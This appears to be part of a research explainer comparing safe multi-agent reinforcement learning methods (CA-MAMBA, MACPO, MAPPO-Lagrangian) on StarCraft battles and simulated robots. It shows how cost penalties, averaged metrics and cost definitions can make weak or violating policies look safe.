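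A high weight on cost can make the agents avoid fighting altogether. Suppose attacking brings 1.2 more reward and 0.8 more cost than expected, while retreating brings 0.5 less reward and 0.3 less cost. With a weight of 1, attacking scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and retreating scores −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the agents learn to attack. With a weight of 5, attacking scores −2.8 and retreating scores 1.0. The agents in the experiment learned to stay out of combat until time ran out, and they incurred the full cost of 8 every time.

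The learner was highly concerned about cost but chose the most costly outcome, apparently because it did not learn that the charge for survivors removed any real benefit from hiding. The charge comes only at the end of the battle, well beyond the 14 steps the agents imagine. The learner also discounts future cost by 1% per step, so a cost of 8 that is 100 steps away counts as 2.9. Estimates from a repeat of the test suggest that the learner hardly anticipated the charge. Its average estimate of future cost was 0.13 at a price of 5, compared with 2.19 at a price of 0.

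The PID controller failed in the same way. It reacted to the first defeats by raising the penalty weight above 8 within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned to fight. The slower rule based on real cost avoided this problem, but after 100,000 interactions its penalty weight was still only about half the best fixed weight. Surprisingly, CA-MAMBA's cost (5.03) and win rate (69%) on 8m were both worse under a cost limit of 4 than under a limit of 0, probably because the looser limit kept the penalty weight too low to be useful.

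CA-MAMBA also often missed its limits. At 100,000 interactions, it met 5 of the 12 nonzero limits in StarCraft and none of the zero ones. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of the nonzero limits after five million interactions, and it was the only method to meet a zero limit, which it did on one easy map.

The penalty test used only three runs per setting, fewer than the five Samvelyan and colleagues recommend. The gap between penalties of 0 and 1 is much larger than the variation between runs, but the gap between 1 and the learned penalty is not. Shmueli and Shperberg also found a weaker effect when they compared the full method with a version that lacked both the penalty and the estimate of future cost. On 8m, the two versions had similar results until about 150,000 interactions and ended about one casualty apart. The size of the benefit on 8m is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

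Penalizing cost is also less likely to help when reward and cost conflict. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, the average cost was several hundred with a penalty weight of 0. With a weight of 1, all six runs met a cost limit of 5 and earned about as much reward as runs with a learned weight, which missed the limit. Under a looser limit of 25, runs with the learned weight already met the limit, while those with the fixed weight of 1 lost 10% to 25% of the reward by reducing cost more than the limit required.

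### Few collisions and no wins

Shmueli and Shperberg tested a second StarCraft cost, which adds 1 at each step for every pair of moving allies that are too close together. A unit that stands still or dies adds nothing, and neither does losing the battle. A policy can therefore have a low cost without any ability to fight.

They compared MACPO after a million interactions with CA-MAMBA after 100,000, both with a limit of zero:

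| Map | MACPO: collision cost | MACPO: wins | CA-MAMBA: collision cost | CA-MAMBA: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 0.00 | 0% | 0.02 | 97% |
| 2s3z | 0.07 | 0% | 0.16 | 79% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 0.00 | 0% | 0.26 | 6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.10 | 0% | 0.86 | 1% |
| 8m | 0.70 | 0% | 0.58 | 71% |

MACPO won no battles on seven of the ten maps in the full comparison, and its cost was 0.10 or less on five of those seven. Ranking the methods by cost first would put MACPO ahead on 3s_vs_3z, even though CA-MAMBA won nearly every battle there with a collision cost only 0.02 higher. On 3s_vs_4z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, CA-MAMBA had a larger increase in cost and won very few battles, so the trade-off was much less attractive.

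How safe a weak learner looks depends on what counts as a cost. When Shmueli and Shperberg trained MACPO on 3s_vs_3z with a casualty limit of zero, it lost every battle and had the highest possible cost. With a collision limit of zero on the same map, it again won no battles but had a perfect safety score.

A cost can also count behaviour that helps the team. On bane_vs_bane, each side has 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings, which attack by blowing themselves up. After 100,000 interactions with the casualty limit set to zero, MAPPO-Lagrangian won 89% of its battles with an average cost of 21.4, while CA-MAMBA won 62% with an average cost of 13.9. Even in the battles it won, MAPPO-Lagrangian lost about 21 of its 24 units. Whether that counts as poor play depends on whether the units matter after the battle, and in SMAC they don't.

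### A robot that becomes less safe as it improves

In the casualty experiments, better fighting usually meant lower cost. Shmueli and Shperberg also tested the algorithms on simulated robots, which incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. In Ant 2×4, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, the results were:

| Algorithm | Interactions | Reward | Cost |
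|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 100,000 | 836 | 0.0 |
| CA-MAMBA | 500,000 | 1,086 | 6.8 |
| CA-MAMBA | 700,000 | 1,614 | 53.1 |
| CA-MAMBA | 800,000 | 1,794 | 82.9 |
| CA-MAMBA | 900,000 | 1,838 | 32.7 |
| CA-MAMBA | 1 million | 1,836 | 17.4 |
| MACPO | 1 million | 268 | 0.2 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 798 | 10.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 439 | 0.1 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,580 | 1.4 |

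After a million interactions, CA-MAMBA earned almost seven times as much reward as MACPO, and both met the limit. MACPO's robot could barely move, so its low cost doesn't show that it had learned to control its speed. CA-MAMBA's robot learned to run and then broke the limit for a substantial part of training.

Shmueli and Shperberg calculated that CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 over its one million training interactions on this task, while MACPO accumulated about 93,000 over ten million and still had a much weaker policy. But over the first million interactions, MACPO's total was lower and almost none of its cost was above the limit. CA-MAMBA's cost above the limit came to about 14,500, mostly between 600,000 and 900,000 interactions. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that CA-MAMBA reduces the cost of reaching a good policy but does not make each interaction safer.

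The average cost over training hides these violations. If every episode lasted its full 1,000 steps, CA-MAMBA trained for 1,000 episodes with an average cost of 23. This is below the limit of 25 because the slow early episodes had almost no cost.

CA-MAMBA outperformed MACPO before it broke the limit. After only 100,000 interactions, its reward was already higher than MACPO's after ten million, and its measured cost was zero. Stopping there would have avoided the later violations, but continuing to a million interactions raised the reward from 836 to 1,836. Whether the extra training was worthwhile depends on the value of that gain and the harm of speeding. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached 1,580 with a much lower final cost, but only after ten times as much experience.

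The penalty weight rose too slowly to prevent CA-MAMBA's violations. It stayed at zero while the robot was slow and was still rising when the cost was highest. Raising it ten times as fast under the same limit did not clearly help, since the final reward of 1,552 and final cost of 22.6 were both within the variation between runs. When Shmueli and Shperberg divided the same kind of robot among four agents instead of two, CA-MAMBA's average cost never reached the limit during training. It finished with a reward of 1,574 and a cost of 0.5, so this method can learn to run without large violations.
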